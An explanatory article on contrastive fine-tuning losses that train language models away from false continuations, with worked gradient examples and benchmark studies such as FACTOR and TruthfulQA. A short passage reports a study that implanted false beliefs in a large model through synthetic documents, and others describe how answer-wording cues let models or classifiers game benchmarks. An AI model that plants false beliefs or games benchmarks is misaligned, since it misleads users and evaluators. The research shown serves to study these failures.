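# Contrastive losses that train language models away from false continuations

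## False continuations and why ordinary training leaves them likely

A language model is a computer program, usually a large neural network, that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a piece of text. It can give a false continuation a higher probability than a true one. Contrastive fine-tuning is a family of methods meant to correct this by further training an existing model. These methods lower the probability of statements that a trusted body of text contradicts, and usually raise the probability of statements that the same text supports. Developers use them to reduce hallucination, which is the production of fluent, plausible but false statements.

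### Tokens, probabilities and the likelihood loss

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position the network computes one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities: it exponentiates each one and divides by the sum of all the exponentials, so that for a token v with logit a(v)

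p(v) = exp(a(v)) / Σ exp(a(u)), summed over every token u in the vocabulary.

Because the probabilities must add up to one, whatever one token loses the others gain.

A continuation is the text that a model scores or produces after a given prefix, or prompt. Its probability is a product over its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. For a prefix x and a continuation y of T tokens,

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁).

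Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The ordinary training objective is minus the log-probability of the text in the training data. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) defines it this way. It is usually called cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood, or more plainly the "likelihood loss". Pretraining, the long first stage, minimises this loss over a very large corpus. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of examples.

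Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, which makes the loss easier to interpret. A model that gives every token of a text a probability of one in twelve has a perplexity of 12 on that text. Lower perplexity means that the model gives the text's tokens higher probabilities on average.

### Three ways for a continuation to go wrong

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) uses the birthplace of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as an example. After the prefix "Yo-Yo Ma was born in", the continuation "Paris" is true. "London" is a false continuation because it makes a claim that contradicts the reference corpus, the body of trusted text used to judge claims. The two continuations form a pair because they share a prefix and one is true and the other false.

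Other continuations are merely unsupported. If a model adds that Ma was born during a thunderstorm, and the corpus contains nothing about the weather that day, the corpus cannot show whether the claim is true. In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) used a classifier that labels a statement as entailed by a source text, refuted by it or neutral. One of their two measures of factuality counts only entailed statements, and their human annotators marked a statement as non-factual whenever they could find no supporting evidence in Wikipedia. Such a strict rule is tolerable for comparing models, but in training it would lower the probability of true statements that the corpus omits.

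A continuation can also contradict its own prefix, and this kind of error can be detected without a corpus. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) call such errors intrinsic, and call errors that contradict the training data or the outside world extrinsic. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in the word DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it returned "2" or "3". The task is difficult partly because the model receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out in a chain of reasoning before it answers, counts correctly.

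In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) measured the problem in dialogue. Under their likelihood-trained model, lines that contradicted an earlier line had an average perplexity of 12.5, compared with 36.7 for neutral lines. Choosing the line with the lower perplexity would select the neutral line over the contradiction only 18% of the time. After a speaker said they did not like running, "I love running" had a perplexity of 25.5, lower than the 29.9 for "I despise running". Li and colleagues suspect that this happens because contradictions tend to reuse words from the sentence they contradict, and a model that handles coherence poorly assigns those words high probability. The model was small by present standards, but the mechanism they propose does not depend on missing knowledge, since the relevant fact was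 in the prefix.

### Why the likelihood loss does not remove them

Ordinary training leaves false continuations likely because the likelihood loss takes no account of truth. Each training step pushes up the logit of the token in the training text with a strength of one minus its probability, and pushes down the logit of every other token with a strength equal to that token's probability. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "London" 0.2 and "France" 0.1, and the training text has "Paris". The step pushes the logit of "Paris" up with a strength of 0.5, "London" down with 0.2 and "France" down with 0.1. "France" would have been a true continuation, but the same rule pushes it down because the formula uses only the observed token and the current probabilities. Over many steps, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. If a fifth of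 the documents that complete the sentence put Ma's birth in London, the probability of "London" that minimizes the loss is 0.2.

When a model has not learned those frequencies well, the loss favours hedging. Tian and colleagues compare a model that nearly always replies "idk, probably Paris?" with one that spreads its probability over many phrasings and many places, including wrong ones. In an invented example, model A gives that one reply a probability of 0.999 and divides the remaining 0.001 evenly among a thousand others. Model B divides its probability evenly among a hundred of those thousand replies, made from twenty cities in five phrasings. If the training text reads "He was born in Paris", which is one of the hundred, A's loss is −ln(0.000001), about 13.8, and B's is −ln(0.01), about 4.6. B therefore has a much lower likelihood loss, even though it is right only one time in twenty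 and A is right 99.9% of the time.

More data on the same fact would eventually cure model B, since every occurrence of "Paris" takes something away from the other nineteen cities. Tian and colleagues accordingly confine the problem to models that underfit their training data and to questions whose answers the data lack. For the second group, Kalai and colleagues prove that errors follow even from a corpus with no false statement in it. Their proof turns generation into a yes-or-no test. Half the test items are valid strings sampled from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random from E, the set of plausible errors. Any language model can serve as the classifier: a string passes as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The model's rate of generating errors is then at least

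2 × (its misclassification rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where V is the set of valid strings and δ is the difference between the total probability that the model and the training distribution place on the strings that pass. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates to one right one, so |V|/|E| is small. Likelihood training makes δ small as well: δ equals the slope of the loss as one scales the probabilities of the passing strings up or down, and a slope other than zero would mean that the training had left an easy improvement unused. What remains is the misclassification rate, which must be high for birthdays that the corpus never mentions, because no pattern lets anyone infer them.

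As a rule of thumb, the bound implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which proved an earlier version, found no statistical reason for pretraining to produce hallucinations about facts that tend to appear more than once, or about systematic matters such as arithmetic. Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace is well documented, so something else must explain why a model answers "London."

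One possible cause is that the corpus repeats the error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists this under "garbage in, garbage out", and *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) adds that an imbalance in the training text can make a false continuation more probable than the correct one, particularly when the correct fact is rare or its wording varies across sources.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether the loss favours truth when true and false text are equally common. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with an error, then compared the probability of the correct solution with the total for that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. A model that only copies frequencies gives the correct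 solution a 50% share. When the errors were random, a model of 86 million parameters reached 59.0%. When every error followed one consistent false rule, the share at that size was 48.8%, and no larger model in the study did better than chance by a meaningful amount. The models then favoured whichever kind of solution was more common. When false solutions made up 60% of the mix, the models ranked the false solution higher in 72% of pairs, and at 80% they did so in 90% of pairs. The models also failed to favour truth in real prose. When Krestnikov mixed Wikipedia paragraphs half and half with copies in which every "Paris" became "Tokyo" and every "France" became "Japan", models picked the true paragraph in 46% to 49% of pairs.

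This preprint has a single author and covers models of at most about three billion parameters. One consistent false rule did lose ground to the truth, for reasons that Krestnikov could not identify. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tests a model of more realistic size, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. It was trained with a pretraining-style loss on 40,000 synthetic documents that assumed some false fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Models trained to accept that cakes bake at 450°F used the figure when they wrote recipes or oven software, and across most kinds of false fact the trained models held their position through several rounds of argument with a second model. They held less firmly to claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as an inverse-cube law of gravity. So a large model's earlier learning offers some resistance to repeated errors, but mostly to glaring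 ones rather than to errors such as a wrong birthplace.

The likelihood loss also cannot mark a statement as false. A corpus may contain the sentence "It is a myth that Yo-Yo Ma was born in London", but training on it raises the probability of each token given the tokens before it, including "London". No term in the loss lowers the probability of "London" after the prefix "Yo-Yo Ma was born in". Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, point out that models are trained on negative examples only in the last stage, when developers use human preferences between good and bad answers.

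Hamdan and Yuret fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 6,615 school science questions with the correct answers, and its accuracy on a multiple-choice test rose from 60% to 66%. The correct answers became more likely, but the plausible wrong answers stayed almost as likely as before. They then fine-tuned a second version on wrong answers and scored each option by the difference between the two versions' log-probabilities, which raised accuracy to 81%. They infer that the first model already had most of the relevant knowledge, but that the probability it gave to plausible alternatives obscured it. The result shows that wrong answers carry usable information. However, the two-model scorer cannot easily write text, so it remains unclear whether one model can learn from that information and still write well.

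Better training text alone does not reliably prevent false continuations. Lee and colleagues found that continuing to train a model on factual text did not guarantee more accurate output.

### The general form of the remedy

Contrastive methods add the missing term. In outline, for a prefix with a true continuation y⁺ and a false one y⁻,

loss = A(y⁺) + α · N(y⁻).

N is a penalty that shrinks as the false continuation becomes less probable. A is either a reward for the true continuation or an anchor term, which keeps true text likely or holds the model close to its starting point. The weight α sets the strength of the penalty relative to the rest of the loss. Some methods combine both parts into a single function of the log-probability gap, which is the log-probability of the true continuation minus that of the false one. Many also keep a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before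 contrastive training, to limit or measure how much the new model differs from it.

A penalty alone is not enough, because lowering the probability of "London" raises that of other tokens, and nothing in N favors "Paris" over "Vienna". In *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, He and Glass (2019) found in preliminary experiments that their penalty on bad replies needed an ordinary likelihood term beside it to preserve the model's original performance. They weighted the likelihood term by 0.1 for one dataset and 1 for two others, which suggests that theory offers little guidance on the choice. The examples do not have to come in matched pairs. Li and colleagues used one collection of acceptable lines and another of contradictions, and note that the two need not share any prefixes.

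According to Welleck and colleagues, neural machine translation researchers were using methods that raise the scores of true examples and lower those of negative ones as early as 2015 and 2017. In 2019, He and Glass used negative training to suppress malicious and repetitive replies, and Welleck and colleagues introduced unlikelihood training, a gentler penalty on unwanted tokens, to stop models from repeating themselves. Li and colleagues applied it to contradictions later that year. Summarisation researchers then adopted ranking losses, which train a model to score better summaries above worse ones. From 2023, preference losses replaced earlier methods for much of this work, especially direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the gap between a preferred and a rejected answer relative to a reference model.

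### The reference corpus as judge and as source

All these losses need a way to decide which continuation is true. A reference corpus can supply the true continuation word for word, evidence for labelling claims that came from elsewhere, or both. Lee and colleagues used Wikipedia for both, training on its text and checking the model's output against its articles. Tian and colleagues used it only for labelling. The model wrote both continuations in each pair, and an automated check against Wikipedia determined which contained the smaller share of unsupported claims.

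A corpus used to check whether continuations are true affects training only through the labels it produces. Its prose style never enters the loss, but the labels inherit every gap in its coverage and every mistake of the checking software. If the corpus instead supplies the true continuation in each pair, that continuation does not need checking, but its wording enters training along with its facts. If a model writes the false continuation, the two then differ in style as well as in truth. A loss that compares only their probabilities does not separate these differences, so it can reward the model for preferring the corpus's style rather than for preferring true statements.

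## Measuring which continuation a model prefers

A baseline measured before training shows how often a model already gives more probability to the true continuation than to the false one. Measuring it requires only a set of such pairs and access to the model's token probabilities.

For each pair, the evaluator feeds the model the prefix followed by the true continuation and adds up the log-probabilities of only the continuation tokens. The evaluator then does the same for the false continuation after the same prefix, and subtracts this second sum from the first to get the log-probability gap. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and "London" 0.2 after "Yo-Yo Ma was born in", the log-probabilities are −0.69 and −1.61 and the gap is 0.92. A positive gap means that the model gives the true continuation a higher probability.

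Spacing, instructions and chat formatting have to stay the same before and after training, since a difference in any of them can change the scores by itself. The evaluator must also decide whether to score an end-of-text token. Without that token, the score for "Paris" covers every text that begins with that word, including "Paris, Texas".

The main measure is the share of pairs in which the model ranks the true continuation first, for which guessing gives 50%. With 1,000 independent pairs and a share near 60%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so a gain of one point could be noise. The distribution of gaps also matters, because the average gap can improve without changing the ranking in any pair. Suppose 70% of pairs have a gap of +2 and 30% have a gap of −1, for a mean of 1.1. If training raises the +2 gaps to +6 and leaves the others unchanged, the mean rises to 3.9, but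 the model still ranks the false continuation first in the same 30% of pairs.

### Summed and per-token scores

When two continuations differ in length, unlike those in the one-word example, the ranking can depend on whether we compare total or per-token log-probabilities. Suppose the true continuation has 8 tokens and a total log-probability of −12, and the false one has 5 tokens and a total of −9. The false continuation's total is higher by 3, so it is about 20 times as probable. Dividing each total by its number of tokens, known as length normalisation, gives −1.5 for the true continuation and −1.8 for the false one, so the true continuation now scores higher.

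The total measures how often sampling would produce that exact text. It penalises length, since no extra token can raise it, so a test with shorter false continuations will understate the model's preference for true ones. The average removes this penalty, but padding a continuation with predictable tokens can raise it. Suppose the false continuation above gained five more tokens that each lowered the total by only 0.1, such as the rest of a long official name. Its total would fall to −9.5, but its average would rise to −0.95, and it would then score higher than the true continuation on both measures.

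Pairs with equal token counts avoid the problem, because the winner is then the same under both scores. When lengths differ, both results are worth reporting, along with the number of pairs whose winner changes. If that number is large, the test is partly measuring length.

### FACTOR: turning a corpus into a test

The best-developed ranking test of this kind is FACTOR (Factual Assessment via Corpus Transformation). Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023) built it automatically from a reference corpus in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*. Their procedure selects one sentence from each document, skipping headlines and sentences of fewer than ten words. That sentence is the true continuation, and everything before it in the document is the prefix. InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, then generates altered versions that contradict the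 sentence. It generates a description of each planned edit before the altered version, which keeps the edits small.

A false continuation has to contain a false claim, be grammatical and differ from the true sentence by only a few words. The last two requirements are meant to stop a model from telling the continuations apart by fluency or style. Muhlgay and colleagues also wanted each false continuation to be internally consistent. If a couple "married in 2010 and divorced in 2017", changing 2017 to 2009 produces an error that a reader can spot without knowing anything about the couple.

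The test uses five types of error for variety. The example document describes a man named Donne, who was appointed the Queen's Representative to the Cook Islands in 1982. In the true continuation, he became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985, after his term. The shares below come from a hand-checked sample of the Wikipedia version.

| Error type | Edit to the true sentence | Share of sample |
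|---|---|---|
| Entity | The post becomes Queen's Representative to the Cook Islands | 42.8% |
| Predicate | "became" turns into "declined the position of" | 25.4% |
| Circumstance | 1985 turns into 1987 | 24.2% |
| Coreference | "he" and "his" turn into "she" and "her" | 4.4% |
| Link | "After" turns into "Before" | 3.2% |

Two filters remove bad candidates. The first keeps a candidate only if a classifier gives at least 0.6 probability that it contradicts the original sentence. For coreference errors the threshold is 0.3, because 0.6 removed nearly all of them. The second rejects any candidate whose average log-probability under the smallest GPT-2 model is more than 0.2 below the original's. The procedure then keeps three false continuations per prefix, of different types where possible. In the Wikipedia sample, annotators judged 97.6% of the selected continuations to be false, 94.0% fluent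 and 87.4% self-consistent.

A model answers an item correctly if it gives the true continuation a higher average log-probability per token than each of the three false ones. Random guessing scores 25%. These scores are not comparable with the percentage of pairs a model gets right, because each item requires the true continuation to win all three comparisons. A model that won each comparison 83% of the time, independently, would score about 57%.

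Muhlgay and colleagues tested 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, with between 110 million and 66 billion parameters. Larger models generally did better within a family, but the best scores were 58.0% on Wikipedia, 68.1% on news and 55.9% on expert answers to specialist questions. Accuracy rose for every GPT-Neo and OPT model they tried when they added a related Wikipedia passage before the model's input, excluding passages from the articles under test.

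Perplexity tracked FACTOR accuracy closely but not perfectly. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, had a slightly lower perplexity on Wikipedia than the 66-billion-parameter OPT model (7.4 against 7.6), yet it scored 53.5% on FACTOR and OPT scored 57.7%. To see which measure better predicted the accuracy of the models' own writing, the researchers had both models continue documents from the point where the false version departed from the true one. Annotators found that, of the continuations that addressed the fact in question, 38.8% of OPT's and 24.8% of GPT-J's gave it correctly. Two models are too few to establish a general rule, but the comparison shows that models with similar perplexity can differ in accuracy. These models are now old, so their absolute scores are little guide to how current ones would perform, but the procedure can still turn any trusted corpus into a test.

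### TruthfulQA and its shortcuts

FACTOR's errors are edits to particular sentences, while TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) covers common misconceptions, with 817 questions written to elicit them. Lin, Hilton and Evans concluded that training objectives other than imitating web text were a more promising way to improve truthfulness than scaling up models alone, which is part of the case for contrastive training.

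The test has two older multiple-choice scores. In MC1, each question has one true answer and several false ones, and counts as correct if the model gives the true answer the highest log-probability. In MC2, each question has several true and several false answers, and the score is the share of their combined probability that the model assigns to the true ones. A model can therefore improve its MC2 score without changing which answer it ranks first.

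Many evaluators later stopped scoring the answers separately and showed the model all the options at once. This made the true answer easier to guess, because several false answers were paraphrases of one another and the true one often stood out. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% without seeing the question. In response, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) introduced a version with one true and one false answer per question in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. Nearly all the models they compared did better on the new version, though one would expect them to do worse if the extra options had been giving the answer away. The paper therefore treats earlier results as probably valid. Scoring answers separately prevents this kind of guessing, since the model never sees the rival answers.

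In the new version, a model can still often pick the true answer without seeing the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on half the items, showing it only the two answer options. It got 83% of the other half right, again without the questions. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, reached 68.9% with a much simpler classifier that used six features of each answer's wording, including word count, hedging and the number of negations. Most of the predictive signal came from negation. *Judging by the Cover* reports that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones. Namjoo and colleagues concede that some of this difference is legitimate, since "No" is often the right reply to a question about a misconception.

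Neither result proves that ordinary models obtain their scores this way. The results matter more for contrastive training, because a model trained on pairs whose true answers tend to begin with "No" can learn to favour "No". Its TruthfulQA score will then rise even if its beliefs about the questions have not changed. *Judging by the Cover* tests something close to this, using questions whose false answers contain the cues and whose true answers are bare assertions. A classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on the full TruthfulQA scored 26.7% on these questions, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The same classifier scored 45.0% when trained on a cleaned subset.

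Namjoo and colleagues made that subset by repeatedly removing the pair that most reinforced the difference in wording and refitting the classifier. They then restored any pairs that did no harm, which left 476 of the 790 pairs. On these, the classifier's AUC, the probability that it scores a random true answer above a random false one, fell from 0.715 to 0.528, where 0.5 is chance.

The question-answering part of HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, is worse. Its false answers average 11.2 words and its true ones 2.3, and the six features reach an AUC of 0.973. False options written by a model seem to make the right answer easier to guess. Chandak and colleagues found that a classifier not given the questions scored 39% on MMLU, an exam-style test where chance is 25%. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is only 10% and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options. Anyone building pairs for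 contrastive training can check them the same way before use, keeping both halves of each pair together in either the training or the test data.

### Scoring one claim under two instructions

All these tests compare two different texts, so wording and length can always interfere. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, avoid this by keeping the text fixed and changing what comes before it. They measure the log-probability of a claim after "The following statement is factually true:" and again after "The following statement is factually false:". For a claim y of L tokens, the contrastive factual evidence is

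E(y) = [log p(y | true instruction) − log p(y | false instruction)] / L,

averaged over five wordings of the two instructions. A positive value means that the claim is more probable as an example of a true statement than as an example of a false one.

The reasoning comes from Bayes' rule. If the model's probabilities under the two instructions matched the real distributions of true and false statements, the undivided difference plus the logarithm of the prior odds of truth would be the log-odds that the claim is true. Real models do not match those distributions, but many of their errors should cancel. For example, a rare surname lowers a claim's probability under both instructions, and the subtraction removes the shared part of that effect. Srey and colleagues prove that the possible error in the resulting confidence shrinks as the errors under the two instructions become more strongly correlated,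 but they do not prove that the correlation is high in practice.

They tested the method on 48,680 short statements in eight languages, using 12 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models of up to 14 billion parameters. The mean AUC was 0.689. The log-probability under the true instruction alone reached 0.631, and the log-probability under the false instruction alone reached 0.603, so most of the gain came from the contrast. Dividing by length made almost no difference (0.689 either way), which is unsurprising because the text is the same under both instructions. Asking the model whether the claim is true and comparing the probabilities of the two replies is simpler and did slightly better, at 0.694.

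Results for the new score varied widely by language. It reached 0.778 in English, where it beat direct questioning, but only 0.581 in Hindi. Its expected calibration error, which measures how far stated confidence departs from accuracy, averaged 0.115, the lowest of the methods compared. This low average is due in large part to Hindi and Thai, where the score hardly separated true from false and its confidence stayed close to one half. Formatting also mattered, as base models given plain text averaged 0.736, while instruction-tuned models given their chat format averaged 0.652.

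This score is useful as a baseline because it needs no false counterpart, so it can cover claims for which nobody has written one. However, it is less direct than a gap. It measures whether the model can tell a true claim from a false one when an instruction brings up whether the claim is true, and a model may do that well and still write "London" after an ordinary prefix.

### What ranking tests miss

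A gap can widen while the true continuation becomes less likely. If training moves the earlier pair's totals from −12 for the true continuation and −9 for the false one to −20 and −25, the gap goes from −3 to +5 and the pair counts as a win, but the true continuation becomes about 3,000 times less probable. The model will almost certainly write something else, and the ranking doesn't show what. Recording both log-probabilities along with their difference takes no extra computation and makes the drop visible.

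Even without such a fall, a model that ranks the true continuation above the false one may still write something false. In the FACTOR study, annotators checked what the larger OPT model wrote when it continued freely from the same point. When the model had ranked the pair correctly, 21.4% of its texts stated the fact correctly, 24.5% contradicted it and the rest did not address it. When it had ranked the pair wrongly, only 2.1% were correct.

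Chandak and colleagues found a similar difference in mathematics, where software can check the answers. They compared Qwen2.5-7B's multiple-choice results on hard problems with its results on the same problems without the options. Agreement was only 0.26 on Scott's π, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In 85% of the disagreements, the model chose the right option but could not solve the problem without the options.

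In Srey and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, the share of correct claims in a model's writing rose even when its ranking score (AUC) barely changed. They trained Qwen-3.5-4B on Hindi statements in two ways. One matched the contrastive evidence for each statement to that of its English translation, and the other matched both underlying log-probabilities. The first raised the AUC on Hindi statements from 0.570 to 0.705, and the second left it at 0.571. When the models wrote short biographies in Hindi, the share of claims judged correct rose from 27.5% to 32.9% with the first method and 32.4% with the second. The second model's share rose partly because it made fewer claims. The first model's correct claims per person rose from 3.2 to 3.6, but the second model's fell to 2.7, a drop that neither the AUC nor the percentage of correct claims shows.

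A test can also mislead because it scores only one wording of each claim, while a model can express the claim in many ways. Suppose a model gives each of four true phrasings a probability of 0.05 and a single false phrasing 0.10. The model fails every pair drawn from these texts, although it is twice as likely to state the truth (0.20 in total) as the error. After training, a model can instead pass the test while still being likely to state a false claim, because the penalised wording has become rare but its paraphrases have not. Testing on reworded pairs kept out of training gives some protection.

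Held-out pairs also have to test different facts from the training pairs. If one sentence about Ma's birthplace is in the training set and another is in the test set, a good score may show only that the model learned that fact. Splitting the data by person, place or event is safer than splitting it by document, which is not always enough. Muhlgay and colleagues drew their test articles from outside the models' training data and still saw scores far above chance, possibly because other articles contained the same facts or because the prefix implied them.

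Another weakness of any fixed test is that its items may end up in later training data. Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *FactBench*, a collection meant to be updated regularly. They selected 1,000 prompts on 150 topics from real conversations with chatbots, favouring those that had drawn many false or uncheckable statements. The most common requests include travel plans, medical questions and recipes, which are very different from the encyclopedia sentences on which developers often train.

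### When the same model labels and judges

Prompts like these have no fixed pair of answers to rank, so another language model usually judges whether each reply is true. In FactBench, Llama 3 70B Instruct splits a reply into separate statements, picks out those worth checking, rewrites them to stand alone, composes the web searches and judges each statement against the evidence. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues report that its verdicts correlate better with human verdicts than those of earlier methods do. But because the same model performs every step, a systematic misreading can affect all of them.

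The danger is greater if the judge also labelled the training pairs. Suppose it labelled 1,000 pairs and got 100 backwards for a consistent reason, such as favouring claims with exact dates. A model that learns these labels perfectly will score 100% with the judge but only 90% against the facts, while a model that always prefers the true continuation will score 90% with the judge. The judge therefore ranks the worse model first, and a model's score rises as it fits the labels more closely, including the wrong ones. Random mistakes would do less harm because they have no pattern for a model to learn.

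A second judge from another developer helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first judge's. A judge given a trusted answer can compare two answers instead of relying on its own knowledge. On the mathematics problems, Chandak and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3's agreement with the true results, measured by Scott's π, was 0.72 when it judged answers unaided and 0.98 when it had the correct answer. A model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with the same help. But mathematical answers are unusually easy to match, and many claims in a biography have no single reference answer.

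Human labels are still the check on these measurements, though they are imperfect. Srey and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna to judge their biographies and then labelled a sample of claims themselves. The judge agreed with the human labels on 75.7% of 109 English claims, and the two human annotators agreed with each other on 88.1%. The judge's agreement with the human labels was higher on the Hindi claims, at 83.1%, but there were only 71 of them and the annotators read machine translations. A judge that errs this often can still detect a gain of five points if it errs equally often on the old model's text and the new model's. To test that assumption, annotators must label randomly drawn claims from both models without knowing which model wrote them.

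## Penalising the false continuation alone

When a baseline shows that a model favours certain false continuations, the most direct response is to train on them with the sign of the ordinary loss reversed. For a token of probability p, this negative likelihood loss is log p, which falls as the token becomes less likely. Many papers call this "gradient ascent" because it increases the ordinary loss instead of decreasing it. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes it as the natural off-the-shelf method whenever a model must suppress or forget an output.

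The unlikelihood loss of Welleck and colleagues is −log(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. Both this loss and log p fall as the token becomes less likely, but this loss cannot go below zero, while log p has no lower limit.

### How hard each loss pushes

Training changes probabilities by changing logits, so what matters is the slope of each loss with respect to the logits. Let the unwanted token have logit a and probability p, and let v be any other token. The softmax function gives

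∂p/∂a = p(1 − p) and ∂p/∂a(v) = −p · p(v).

The slope of log p with respect to p is 1/p, and the slope of −log(1 − p) is 1/(1 − p). Multiplying each by the two expressions above gives the gradients. A training step moves every logit against its gradient:

| Loss | Change to the unwanted token's logit | Change to the logit of any other token v |
|---|---|---|
| Negative likelihood | −(1 − p) | +p(v) |
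| Unlikelihood | −p | +p(v) · p/(1 − p) |

Negative likelihood pushes the unwanted token down with a strength of 0.7 when the token's probability p is 0.3, and 0.999 when p is 0.001, so the push is strongest when the token already has almost no probability. With unlikelihood, the strength is 0.3 at p = 0.3 and 0.001 at p = 0.001, so the push fades as the token becomes less likely.

Research on unlearning, which tries to remove chosen material from a trained model, shows the damage that an unfading push can do. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) describes a run of gradient ascent with no other term to restrain the model. Within tens of steps, the loss on text the model was meant to retain exploded, and the model ended up writing noise. The paper treats the method as a counterexample and leaves it out of its comparison of 14 other methods. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) adds that training can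 satisfy this objective by raising the logits of other tokens as well as by lowering the target's. The right-hand column of the table shows that both losses do some of this at every step.

Each entry in the unlikelihood row is the entry above it multiplied by p/(1 − p), the odds of the unwanted token. At a single position, the two losses therefore push in the same direction and differ only in how strongly they push.

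### A four-token example

Suppose that after "Yo-Yo Ma was born in" a model gives "London" a probability of 0.50, "Vienna" 0.30, "Paris" 0.15 and everything else 0.05. The training data include "Vienna" as a false continuation but do not include "London". The table shows the result of one training step of size one, applied directly to the logits.

| Next token | Before | Negative likelihood: logit change | Probability after | Unlikelihood: logit change | Probability after |
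|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London (false) | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0.69 | +0.21 | 0.59 |
| Vienna (false, penalised) | 0.30 | −0.70 | 0.12 | −0.30 | 0.21 |
| Paris (true) | 0.15 | +0.15 | 0.145 | +0.06 | 0.152 |
| Other | 0.05 | +0.05 | 0.04 | +0.02 | 0.05 |

With negative likelihood, the probability of "London" rises slightly more than that of "Vienna" falls. "Paris" becomes slightly less likely even though its logit rises, because London's logit rises more and softmax probabilities depend on the differences between logits. Researchers call this shift of probability towards the token that was already most likely the squeezing effect. The unlikelihood step makes "Paris" very slightly more likely, but "London" again gains nearly all the probability that "Vienna" loses.

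After five steps of negative likelihood, "Vienna" has a probability of about 0.0001, "London" has reached 0.99 and "Paris" has fallen below 0.01. After five steps of unlikelihood, "Vienna" is at 0.09, "London" at 0.74 and "Paris" at 0.13. These results are less extreme only because unlikelihood moves the probabilities more slowly along nearly the same path. After three of its steps, "Vienna" is at 0.13, "London" at 0.69 and "Paris" at 0.14, almost exactly where a single step of negative likelihood put them. A smaller learning rate would have had the same effect here. Unlikelihood's real advantage is that it slows down separately at each token, which matters when a training run covers thousands of tokens that need different amounts of correction.

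The example simplifies by adjusting the logits directly. A real network computes its logits from weights that it uses for every prefix, so each training step also shifts predictions elsewhere in the text.

Adding a likelihood term for "Paris" at the same position changes the outcome. In the combined loss of Welleck and colleagues, with weight α on the penalty, the logit of a token v that is neither the true nor the penalised one changes by

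−p(v) · [1 − α · p/(1 − p)].

With α = 1, the loss pushes such tokens down when the penalised token's probability is below 0.5 and up when it is above 0.5. In the example, London's logit now falls by 0.29 and Paris's rises by 0.91. One step brings both probabilities to about 0.39 and leaves Vienna's at 0.17.

This remedy needs the correct token at the position of the error. *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training* (Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi, 2024) points out that a collection of flagged errors contains no such corrections. Training can still apply the likelihood loss to the acceptable tokens elsewhere in the sentence, but that does not determine what replaces the flagged token. It also does not fully restrain negative likelihood, because the penalty can fall without limit and so outweigh the likelihood terms, which cannot fall below zero.

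### Contradictions in dialogue

In 2019, Li and colleagues tested unlikelihood on the kind of contradiction that their likelihood-trained dialogue model had rated highly. They used Dialogue NLI, a set of sentence pairs from conversations in which each speaker plays a character based on a short description. Crowdworkers had labelled each sentence with a "triple", a structured record of the relation it states. Comparing two sentences' triples showed whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither.

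The training set had about 110,000 contradicting pairs and 110,000 neutral ones. It also had 95,000 entailing pairs that had occurred together in a real conversation and 105,000 noisier ones that matched only through their triples. Li and colleagues first trained a Transformer with eight encoder and eight decoder layers on about 2.2 billion examples from Reddit. They then applied the likelihood loss to the entailing and neutral lines and the unlikelihood loss, multiplied by a weight α, to every token of the contradictions. They do not report α for this experiment, but they tried values from 1 to 1,000 in a separate one on overused words.

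For the test, the model scored possible second lines, and its choice in each pair was the line with the lower perplexity.

| Type of second line | Preferred to a contradiction: before | After | Perplexity: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailing, same conversation | 72% | 96% | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| Entailing, by triple only | 41% | 85% | 17.5 | 26.6 |
| Neutral | 18% | 78% | 36.7 | 39.4 |
| Contradicting | | | 12.5 | 248.9 |
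| Ordinary conversation | | | 11.4 | 11.9 |

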